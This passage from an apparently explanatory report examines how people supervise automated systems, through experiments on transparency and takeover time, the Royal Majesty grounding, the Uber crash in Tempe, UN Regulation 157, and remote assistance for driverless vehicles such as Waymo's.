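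How carefully people check a machine also depends on how reliable it usually is. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), whose experiment the 2024 paper describes, told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. Greater transparency helped people reject bad advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability ones, probably because they did not examine the explanation closely when they expected the advice to be right. This is worrying for safety because a machine good enough to put on the road will usually be right.

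### Confidence ratings

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a confidence rating with each piece of advice. "Highly confident" meant the advice was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. When the rating was lower, students rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. The gains and losses cancelled out, so students with ratings did no better overall than students without them.

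An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter did find a benefit for pilots dealing with ice in flight. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to how often the advice was right at a given confidence rating. In the pilots' experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did better by doing the opposite. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following if the supervisor has no other information and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

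Where the two mistakes differ in severity, a designer can work out when a rating should change the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *H* the harm if the machine wrongly acts, and *D* the harm if the supervisor wrongly refuses. Approving risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and refusing risks *p* × *D*. Approval is the better choice only if

**p > H / (H + D)**

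If wrongly acting is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the supervisor should approve only when *p* exceeds 90%. A rating of 60% would then be a clear reason to refuse, although it made no difference to the best choice in the students' task. Ratings of 95% and 99% would both support approval, so showing the difference between them would take up space without changing the decision. This assumes that the ratings are accurate, which a designer has to check against the machine's record.

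Explaining beforehand how a decision aid works may help people more than giving them a confidence estimate with each recommendation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) ran two experiments in which people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. In one, the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, and participants followed its recommendations more often and performed better. In the other, a confidence estimate accompanied each recommendation and brought no benefit. The improvement in the first experiment came from greater compliance, so it is not evidence that people became better at spotting the aid's mistakes.

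### When extra information gets in the way

Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a simulated town while software suggested route changes. Bhaskara's review describes three versions of the software's message. The shortest gave only the recommendation. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and people who saw it accepted fewer bad suggestions. The longest also included the age of the report, such as one hour, and with this version the improvement disappeared. An hour-old fog report may be out of date, and the message did not help participants judge whether it was. If the age of a report matters, the screen should show what it implies, such as "fog may have cleared".

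Extra information can also slow people down. In another of Wright's experiments, people who planned a route for soldiers and a robot spent longer at each checkpoint when the screen showed reasons. They used more fuel when it also showed predictions about resources than when it showed the reasons alone. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people who watched a robot cross an obstacle course understood its reasoning and likely future best when the screen included predicted outcomes. Also showing how uncertain the predictions were did not improve their understanding further.

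These are exceptions to a generally favourable pattern. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and concluded that transparency tends to improve awareness and performance without adding workload. The conclusion covers people who respond to a machine's proposals or supervise with the power to intervene, but not people who only monitor. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, adds an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised an automatic system for avoiding collisions at sea. The amount of transparency affected their awareness and performance, but not their workload. The experiment is more relevant to real supervision than most of the research because the participants knew the job.

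Most of the other experiments described here asked people to choose between plans before anything moved, so they tested consent. Their results are less informative about vetoes, because the time to veto can run out while the supervisor is still reading the explanation.

The experiments also support Cook and Smallman's distrust of user preferences. In Wright's convoy study, the message that included the reason produced the fewest wrong acceptances but received the lowest usability ratings. Stowers and colleagues found that the fullest screen had the highest rate of correct acceptances but the lowest usability score, although they did not publish enough detail to show whether the differences were significant. In both cases, a designer who chose the design that users rated highest might have rejected a more effective one.

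### Motion that reveals the goal

A person standing next to a robot may have no screen and must judge what it will do next from how it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguish two properties that designers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

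Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table, and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line to that cup, but for much of the way the hand is also heading roughly towards the left cup. Swinging the hand out to the right first is less efficient but rules out the left cup sooner.

Dragan and colleagues score legibility by the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal at each moment, averaged over the whole movement:

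**legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt**

The weight *f(t)* is the time remaining, *T* − *t*, so an early clue counts more than a late one. The probability calculation assumes that observers expect efficient movement. The less efficient a path is compared with the most efficient route to a cup, the less probable that cup becomes.

In this example, which uses made-up distances, the cups are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right, and both are equally likely at first. The cost of a path is its length in units of 10 centimetres. The curved path is 8, 12 and 12 centimetres to the right of the starting point when the hand is 10, 20 and 30 centimetres forward.

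| Progress of the hand | Probability of the right cup, straight path | Probability of the right cup, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 54% | 62% |
| Half | 61% | 72% |
| Three quarters | 73% | 80% |
| Weighted average (legibility) | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The curved path is only about 2.5 centimetres longer, and an observer is as sure which cup the robot will take after a quarter of it as after half of the straight one. This gives someone more time to stop the robot from taking the wrong cup. The exact percentages depend on how strongly people expect efficient movement, which a designer would have to measure.

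The score also rises with exaggeration, so Dragan and colleagues subtract a penalty for inefficient paths. If the hand swings out too far, people may think it is reaching for something else. Legible motion can also mislead a supervisor who already knows the goal from a screen, because the detour may look like a fault. In that case the straight path is better, or the screen should show the curve before the robot follows it.

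### Mode changes and the Royal Majesty

Good information about the next action is no use if the supervisor is wrong about the system's mode. Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a system is in one mode but it is in another, so it responds to a situation in a way the person does not expect.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within roughly an hour, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It sounded an alarm for about one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small type. The crew did not notice, and the autopilot continued to steer by the estimated position. On the evening of 10 June the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, but nobody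 was hurt.

The NTSB investigated the grounding and found failings in both the crew and the equipment. The officers relied on the GPS position and did not check it against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that was working. One officer did not see a buoy he expected to pass but told the captain he had. The GPS receiver signalled that its data were no longer valid, but the autopilot's software did not recognise the signal. The bridge system compared the receiver's position with its own estimate, but both relied on the same compass and speed log, so they drifted in the same way and the comparison raised no alarm.

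An average drift of half a mile an hour is hard to notice at any single glance. After one hour it might not matter, and after 34 it put the ship on a shoal. A warning that only names the new mode leaves the crew to work that out for themselves. The case suggests several rules for announcing a change of mode:

1. Say what has changed and what it means, in words: "No satellite position since 12:52. Position is an estimate and is getting worse."
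2. Keep the message on the screen for as long as the mode lasts. A sound can draw attention to the change but cannot be the only record of it.
3. Put the message where the supervisor looks when judging the machine's progress. On a map, a circle around the ship that grows every hour would be harder to overlook than two letters on a separate receiver.
4. Pass the warning to every device that uses the data, and make each one respond to it.
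5. Check the data against an independent source, because two estimates from the same sensors can agree and both be wrong.
6. If the new mode is less safe, make the machine ask for consent to continue, or fall back to a safe state when nobody answers.

The rules apply only to important changes. If a robot sounded an alarm each time it switched between following a corridor and turning a corner, its supervisor would soon learn to ignore it.

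### A worked screen for a delivery robot

A delivery robot travels along pavements on its own but needs a person's consent to cross a main road. It has stopped at the kerb of a road 9 metres wide with a speed limit of 30 km/h. A bend to the left hides any traffic more than 70 metres away. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, so it needs 7.5 seconds to cross. The supervisor's screen shows the following items, from top to bottom.

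1. **Mode:** "Stopped at kerb. Waiting for your approval to cross." The words stay until the mode changes, and the time of the last change stands beside them.
2. **Goal:** "Deliver parcel to 18 Mill Road, 240 m away."
3. **Perception:** a live camera image with outlines around the vehicles and people that the software has detected. Shading covers the road beyond the bend. If the image is more than a second old, the screen displays its age in large type and disables the button for crossing.
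4. **Planned action and timing:** "Cross to the far kerb. Starts when you approve. Takes 7.5 seconds." The route is a dashed line on the image and becomes solid after approval.
5. **Confidence:** "At 30 km/h, a car from behind the bend would arrive in 8.4 seconds." Together with the crossing time, this gives the supervisor a margin of 0.9 seconds to judge, which a label such as "87% safe" would conceal.
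6. **Limits:** "Cannot see past the bend. Not safe if a car comes faster than 34 km/h." This is the speed at which a car would cover 70 metres in 7.5 seconds, assuming that the driver does not brake.
7. **Conditions for changing course:** "Before starting, waits if a vehicle appears. Once in the road, continues to the far side unless something blocks the way."
8. **If nobody answers:** "Stays at the kerb."
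9. **Controls:** "Cross now", "Keep waiting" and "Use the traffic lights, 6 minutes longer". Each button names what the robot will do, so the supervisor does not have to guess the effect of a yes or a no.

Battery level, motor temperature and the other deliveries of the day stay on a separate page unless one of them affects the crossing.

Suppose the supervisor has just watched two cars come round the bend at what looks like 50 km/h. At that speed a car would arrive in about 5 seconds, while the robot was still in the road. The supervisor sees the problem from the sixth item and sends the robot to the traffic lights.

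## Keeping the supervisor ready to take over

The delivery robot's supervisor avoided an accident because he was watching the screen and had just seen two cars come round the bend. After a hundred uneventful crossings, he might have been checking his phone instead.

### Attention, trust and skill

In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, people who had worked under full automation did worst after it failed, and they also understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out answers to passively receiving them.

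Three problems can leave a supervisor unready. A supervisor whose attention lapses misses something he could have seen. One who trusts the machine too much doesn't look, or looks and does nothing, because he expects the machine to cope. One who has lost skill sees the problem and acts, but acts badly. These problems need different remedies. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can catch a lapse, but it won't correct a belief that the car can handle roadworks or restore the ability to control a skid. Over-trust often leads to lapses, however, because people stop watching a machine they expect to be right.

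### How long drivers take

Most studies of takeovers put drivers in an emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers need when nothing is urgent, such as when the car is about to leave a motorway. Twenty-six people drove a simulated car that could steer itself, and either monitored it or read a newspaper until it signalled them to take over. They took over more slowly when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

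The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore advises designers to allow for the whole range of times, not just the average.

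*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. The means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This standard deviation measures variation between conditions rather than between drivers, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many drivers would respond in time. Drivers can vary much more. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

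Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review of 25 studies, Eriksson and Stanton found a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign of an emergency rather than an alert driver.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much various conditions matter. Their baseline is an urgent takeover from a Level 3 system with an audible alert, no other traffic and a driver who is looking at something but not holding it. Each row of the table changes one condition.

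| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The driver must take other traffic into account | 2.58 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Real takeovers are probably slower than these estimates. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly. Some studies also left out participants who never responded, which made their average times look faster. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe time budget from their averages, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

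### Hands on the wheel before understanding

In many of these experiments, a driver counts as having taken over once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. At that moment the driver has control of the car but may not know what is in the next lane.

Drivers who have enough time check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take over. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. An alert that gets hands onto the wheel half a second sooner may therefore achieve very little. A designer who times only the first movement of the wheel won't measure how long the driver takes to understand the situation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that experimenters also report how close the car came to a collision and how sharply it braked or swerved.

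### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

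| Seconds before impact | Software and car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. Speed is 44 mph. | Looking down towards her phone, as she has been for a fraction of a second |
| 5.2 | The classification changes to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
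| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins. | Looks up at about 1 second |
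| 0.2 | The suppression ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Speed is 39 mph | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | Speed is 37 mph | Brakes |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

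Uber had deliberately suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. If an emergency required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than the software allowed, the car did nothing for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was expected to take over, although no alert told her to. If a crash was still avoidable after that, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

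That choice mattered in Tempe. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take hold, it would have hit her at about 27 mph. These are rough calculations from the recorded speeds, and the car's limit on abrupt braking would have made the real reduction smaller.

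The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same road. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The operator could respond quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the automated driving system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. But the alert before the crash sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman it hit.

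Uber had also removed protections that might have compensated for a distracted operator:

- The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, the standard system avoided the woman in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors would work ideally, so these results are probably optimistic.
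- Until autumn 2017 each car had carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made the recording simpler.
- A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also mentions the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact. In a test at the scene, an officer driving the Volvo saw a stand-in from 637 feet away, or nearly 10 seconds at 45 mph. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look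 for, so detecting the woman was harder than the test suggests.

### Countermeasures

**Driver monitoring** has to work while there is still time to respond. Uber's camera could only help managers discipline operators afterwards. In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down seven times, for at least 3 seconds each time, so a system that sounded an alarm after 3 seconds would have warned her repeatedly. Uber added real-time monitoring when it resumed testing.

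A cheaper method is to check for hands on the wheel, but this is a poor measure of attention. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 103 Tesla users, who reported that such checks were easy to get around or misunderstand. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

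**Escalating warnings** are for drivers who miss the first alert. The first alert should make a sound or vibrate, since someone reading a message may not notice a light on the dashboard. In the few experiments that directly compared the two types, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert. If the driver does not respond, the car can strengthen the warning, then slow down, and finally stop, because drivers will eventually ignore warnings they don't have to obey.

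**A staged handover** gives the driver time to understand the scene before the machine gives up control. Uber's car had one for predictable events. When it was about to leave the mapped area, it gave an early alert, and if the operator did nothing, it sounded a second alert and began to slow down. Uber provided no such stages for emergencies, when the operator most needed help. However, alerting her earlier, by warning her about every object the software could not classify, might have taught her to ignore the warnings.

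**Limits on shift length** help with fatigue, but shifts have to be very short to help with vigilance. Uber allowed 10 hours of driving a day, required a break after 4.5 hours and recommended one every 2.5 hours. None of these limits would have prevented the crash, which happened after about 45 minutes of driving and 19 minutes of uninterrupted automation. Bainbridge puts effective visual attention at half an hour, which suggests rotating people between watching and driving several times a shift, though this would not have stopped the operator from watching television.

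**Manual practice** maintains driving skill, and takeover drills teach drivers to resume control. The drills should be unexpected, because drivers who can anticipate a request respond about half a second faster. Practice does much less to keep drivers attentive. Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, on roads and on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the Tempe crash.

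### Knowing when to step in

A supervisor who is paying attention still has to judge whether the machine needs help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this judgement with 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and five experienced). Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to go to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

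Novices intervened earliest, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced operators gave it more time to recover and intervened closer to the planned point of failure. Most people placed the new destination near the robot. The experienced operators directed it away from the obstacle, while in one tunnel novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage where it would have difficulty.

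The robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, but the difference was not significant after help from novices. In one tunnel, the robot did better with no help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediates (4.2), although only 19 people answered that question. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help.

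The differences between groups are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The 108 trials came from 27 people, each tested in four tunnels, but the analysis appears to treat the trials as independent observations. Four decisions by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the tests probably overstate the evidence. The experienced group also had only five members. Because the participants had nothing else to do and were expecting trouble, the study tested their judgement but not their vigilance.

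The experienced operators' patience suits a robot stuck in a tunnel, which loses only time, but it would be a bad rule for driving. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers in autonomous cars, who had learned to brake, steer or take over early because they knew the software's weaknesses. Experts in both settings seem to time their interventions according to how much harm waiting could do. However, if safety drivers keep correcting a fault before anything happens, the manufacturer may not discover it.

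### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires driver monitoring, escalating warnings and a staged handover. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

1. **Before any request,** the car checks that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. Without them it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.
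2. **At 0 seconds,** the takeover request begins, and the car continues to drive. If it knows about the reason in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before that point.
3. **By 4 seconds,** the request must become more intense if the driver has not responded.
4. **At 10 seconds or later,** the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver still has not taken over. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It can begin sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure.

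From 130 km/h, that braking takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre, so he has at least 19 seconds to respond. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken longer, but the car stops even if the driver doesn't respond. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than an uncontrolled one, but it is still a hazard to the traffic behind.

Under the regulation, if a driver responds to a takeover request by holding the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that he is attentive, for example because he is looking at the road or the mirrors. Checking his gaze cannot establish whether he has understood the traffic. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, whereas Uber's arrangement in Tempe left this to the driver.

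### Supervised driving by consumers

Regulation 157 does not cover Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Like the operator in Tempe, their drivers have to notice problems themselves, but usually have no professional training. Mukherjee and colleagues cite official US guidance that an average driver may be unable to tell a good Level 2 system from a Level 3 one. Drivers more easily forget that they are responsible for watching as the car drives better.

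In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver. In April 2024 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

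NHTSA later opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving. The first, in October 2024, followed four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second, in October 2025, followed reports that cars had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. In the second, NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, but it is right to examine response time, because if a car turns into the wrong lane without warning, even an attentive driver may have only a second or two to stop it.

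### Redesigning the task

Vigilance research suggests that training largely fails to make people good at watching for something that almost never happens. Training can improve a driver's response to an emergency, but Uber's operator had been trained and still watched television. The best solution is to change the task so that it no longer depends on hours of uninterrupted watching.

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose one way to keep air traffic controllers ready to take over. The automation handles the routine separation of aircraft while the controller makes longer-term plans. When the automation reaches the limit of its authority, it consults the controller instead of handing over the task.

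In their example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but that would take it too near the border of the next controller's airspace. A left turn would also work but would make the flight longer. The automation cannot ask the neighbouring controller for permission, so it presents the choice to its own controller before it is too late for the aircraft to turn. It monitors what the controller is doing to pick a good time to ask. The controller then has to decide on only one trade-off, without hurriedly reconstructing the whole traffic situation.

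The proposal is plausible but untested. Nylin and colleagues played through a scripted scenario in a simulator with an imaginary automated system, and did not measure how controllers performed. The proposal also needs a default action for when the controller does not respond, which in this case could be the left turn. The design works only if the automation detects its limits in time. In Tempe the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to consult anybody.

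For cars, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to give drivers more time. Where that time is still too short for a person to react, the car has to brake by itself. Uber made both kinds of change after the Tempe crash. Its new software no longer suppressed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision without the operator's help. Uber also put a second person back in the car.

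## Answering a driverless vehicle's request for help

Uber's test cars had someone on board to take over, but a commercial robotaxi usually has no driver. When its software cannot interpret something on the road, it sends a request for help to an assistant in an office, possibly in another state or on another continent.

Most of these assistants provide remote assistance, giving information or advice to an ADS that keeps driving itself. A few can also do some remote driving, which means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from a distance. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies questions about both. Their replies allow a comparison of how the companies work, although each company was defending itself to a critic and withheld some of the figures he asked for.

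Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, gave a typical answer in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). It said that an assistant can advise a truck about an unusual road closure, for example, but the truck acts on the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so.

### From request to outcome

Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent looks at the scene, replies and returns to a pool to wait for another car. According to Waymo's letter, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the ADS resolves the vast majority of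 requests before the agent answers.

When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. If the agent cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it. Zoox's assistants can see what the automated driving system detects and what it intends to do, which the delivery robot's screen also shows.

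The ADS then accepts, delays or rejects the answer. Waymo has published a video in which an agent suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

The car can veto what a remote assistant proposes. This reverses the roles in a cockpit, where the pilot can refuse what the autopilot proposes. When the car draws up the plan itself, as at Motional, it needs the assistant's consent and must then check the road again before it moves.

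The machine's veto is useful because the car checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, while the assistant may be looking at a slightly old picture. But the software can reject only advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the path. If it asked a question because it could not work out the answer, it may have nothing to check the reply against.

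### What each company allows

The table compares five of the companies. Latency here means the one-way delay in sending information between the vehicle and the assistant, excluding the assistant's thinking time. The worst-case figures for Zoox and May Mobility come from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies.

| Company | What an assistant may do | Can a person move the vehicle? | If the connection or the assistant fails | Stated latency |
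|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | The car drives on until it finds a place to pull over | Median of 150 ms from US centres and 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | The car can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | Not given |
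| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | No | Not given, but the system blocks expired commands | Usually 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given, but the system checks the connection before it accepts commands | Not given |

Tesla is the only one of the five that openly allows remote driving. An operator can take control only when the car is at 2 mph or less and every other option has failed. Tesla says in its letter that it allows this so an operator can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

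Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but one of its tools is a borderline case. A specialist can make a stopped car move forward a short distance at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle, to get it from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. The specialist decides that the car will move, which is more than advice, but does not steer it continuously. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

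### How much the delay matters

Delay is dangerous in remote driving because it affects both what the driver sees and when the car responds. If latency is 300 milliseconds in each direction, the driver sees an obstacle 0.3 seconds late, and the command to brake takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive. In those 0.6 seconds, the car travels about 8 metres at 30 mph, 2.7 metres at 10 mph and half a metre at 2 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time. A low speed limit therefore protects people even when the connection is poor. Tesla did not disclose its latency, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its cars.

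Remote advice is less sensitive to delay than remote driving. Waymo's overseas centres add a tenth of a second each way compared with its American ones, which is small next to the several seconds an agent needs to read the question and look at the scene. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It accepts that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but objects that companies have been left to set their own limits. The companies' figures vary widely. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, while Motional reported 300 from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction.

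The total time from question to answer would be a better measure of risk. If an agent takes eight seconds, a pedestrian who was on the pavement in the first image may be in the road when the answer arrives, and only the car's own check can prevent a collision. Waymo's letter gives neither the average nor the slowest total times, so the time test cannot use this measure.

### The wrong answer in Austin

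In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked for help. Although it was clear daylight, the agent wrongly answered "No," which led the car to pass the bus.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses the case to dispute the companies' assurance that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. Lack of a US licence seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because the agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres and the complaint about licences concerns its staff abroad. A slow connection also seems an unlikely explanation, because the bus stood still with its stop arms out and would have looked much the same in an image half a second old.

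The NTSB has not yet determined why the car followed the agent's answer, but the wording of the prompt suggests a possible cause. The software asked the agent a factual question, whether the bus had active signals. If it had none, the car could lawfully pass, and if the path was clear, a collision check would find no problem. The car's veto would then have worked as intended and still let the car go.

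A safer design would treat the two answers differently. One agent's "yes" is enough, because it keeps the car stopped. Since a "no" lets the car go, the car could require a second agent to agree, or stay stopped while its own cameras still detect flashing red lights. Passing could kill a child, while waiting takes perhaps half a minute, so under the rule that approval makes sense only if *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *D*), even a small remaining doubt should keep the car waiting.

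Waymo's cars had also passed school buses when no one had given them a wrong answer. The company's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive it on to clear the way. Waymo updated all the affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and later formally recalled 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault.

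The update programmed the vehicles to stay stopped for an active school bus, but it could not prevent an agent from wrongly indicating that the bus was inactive. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes, so it is unknown how many involved an agent's mistake.

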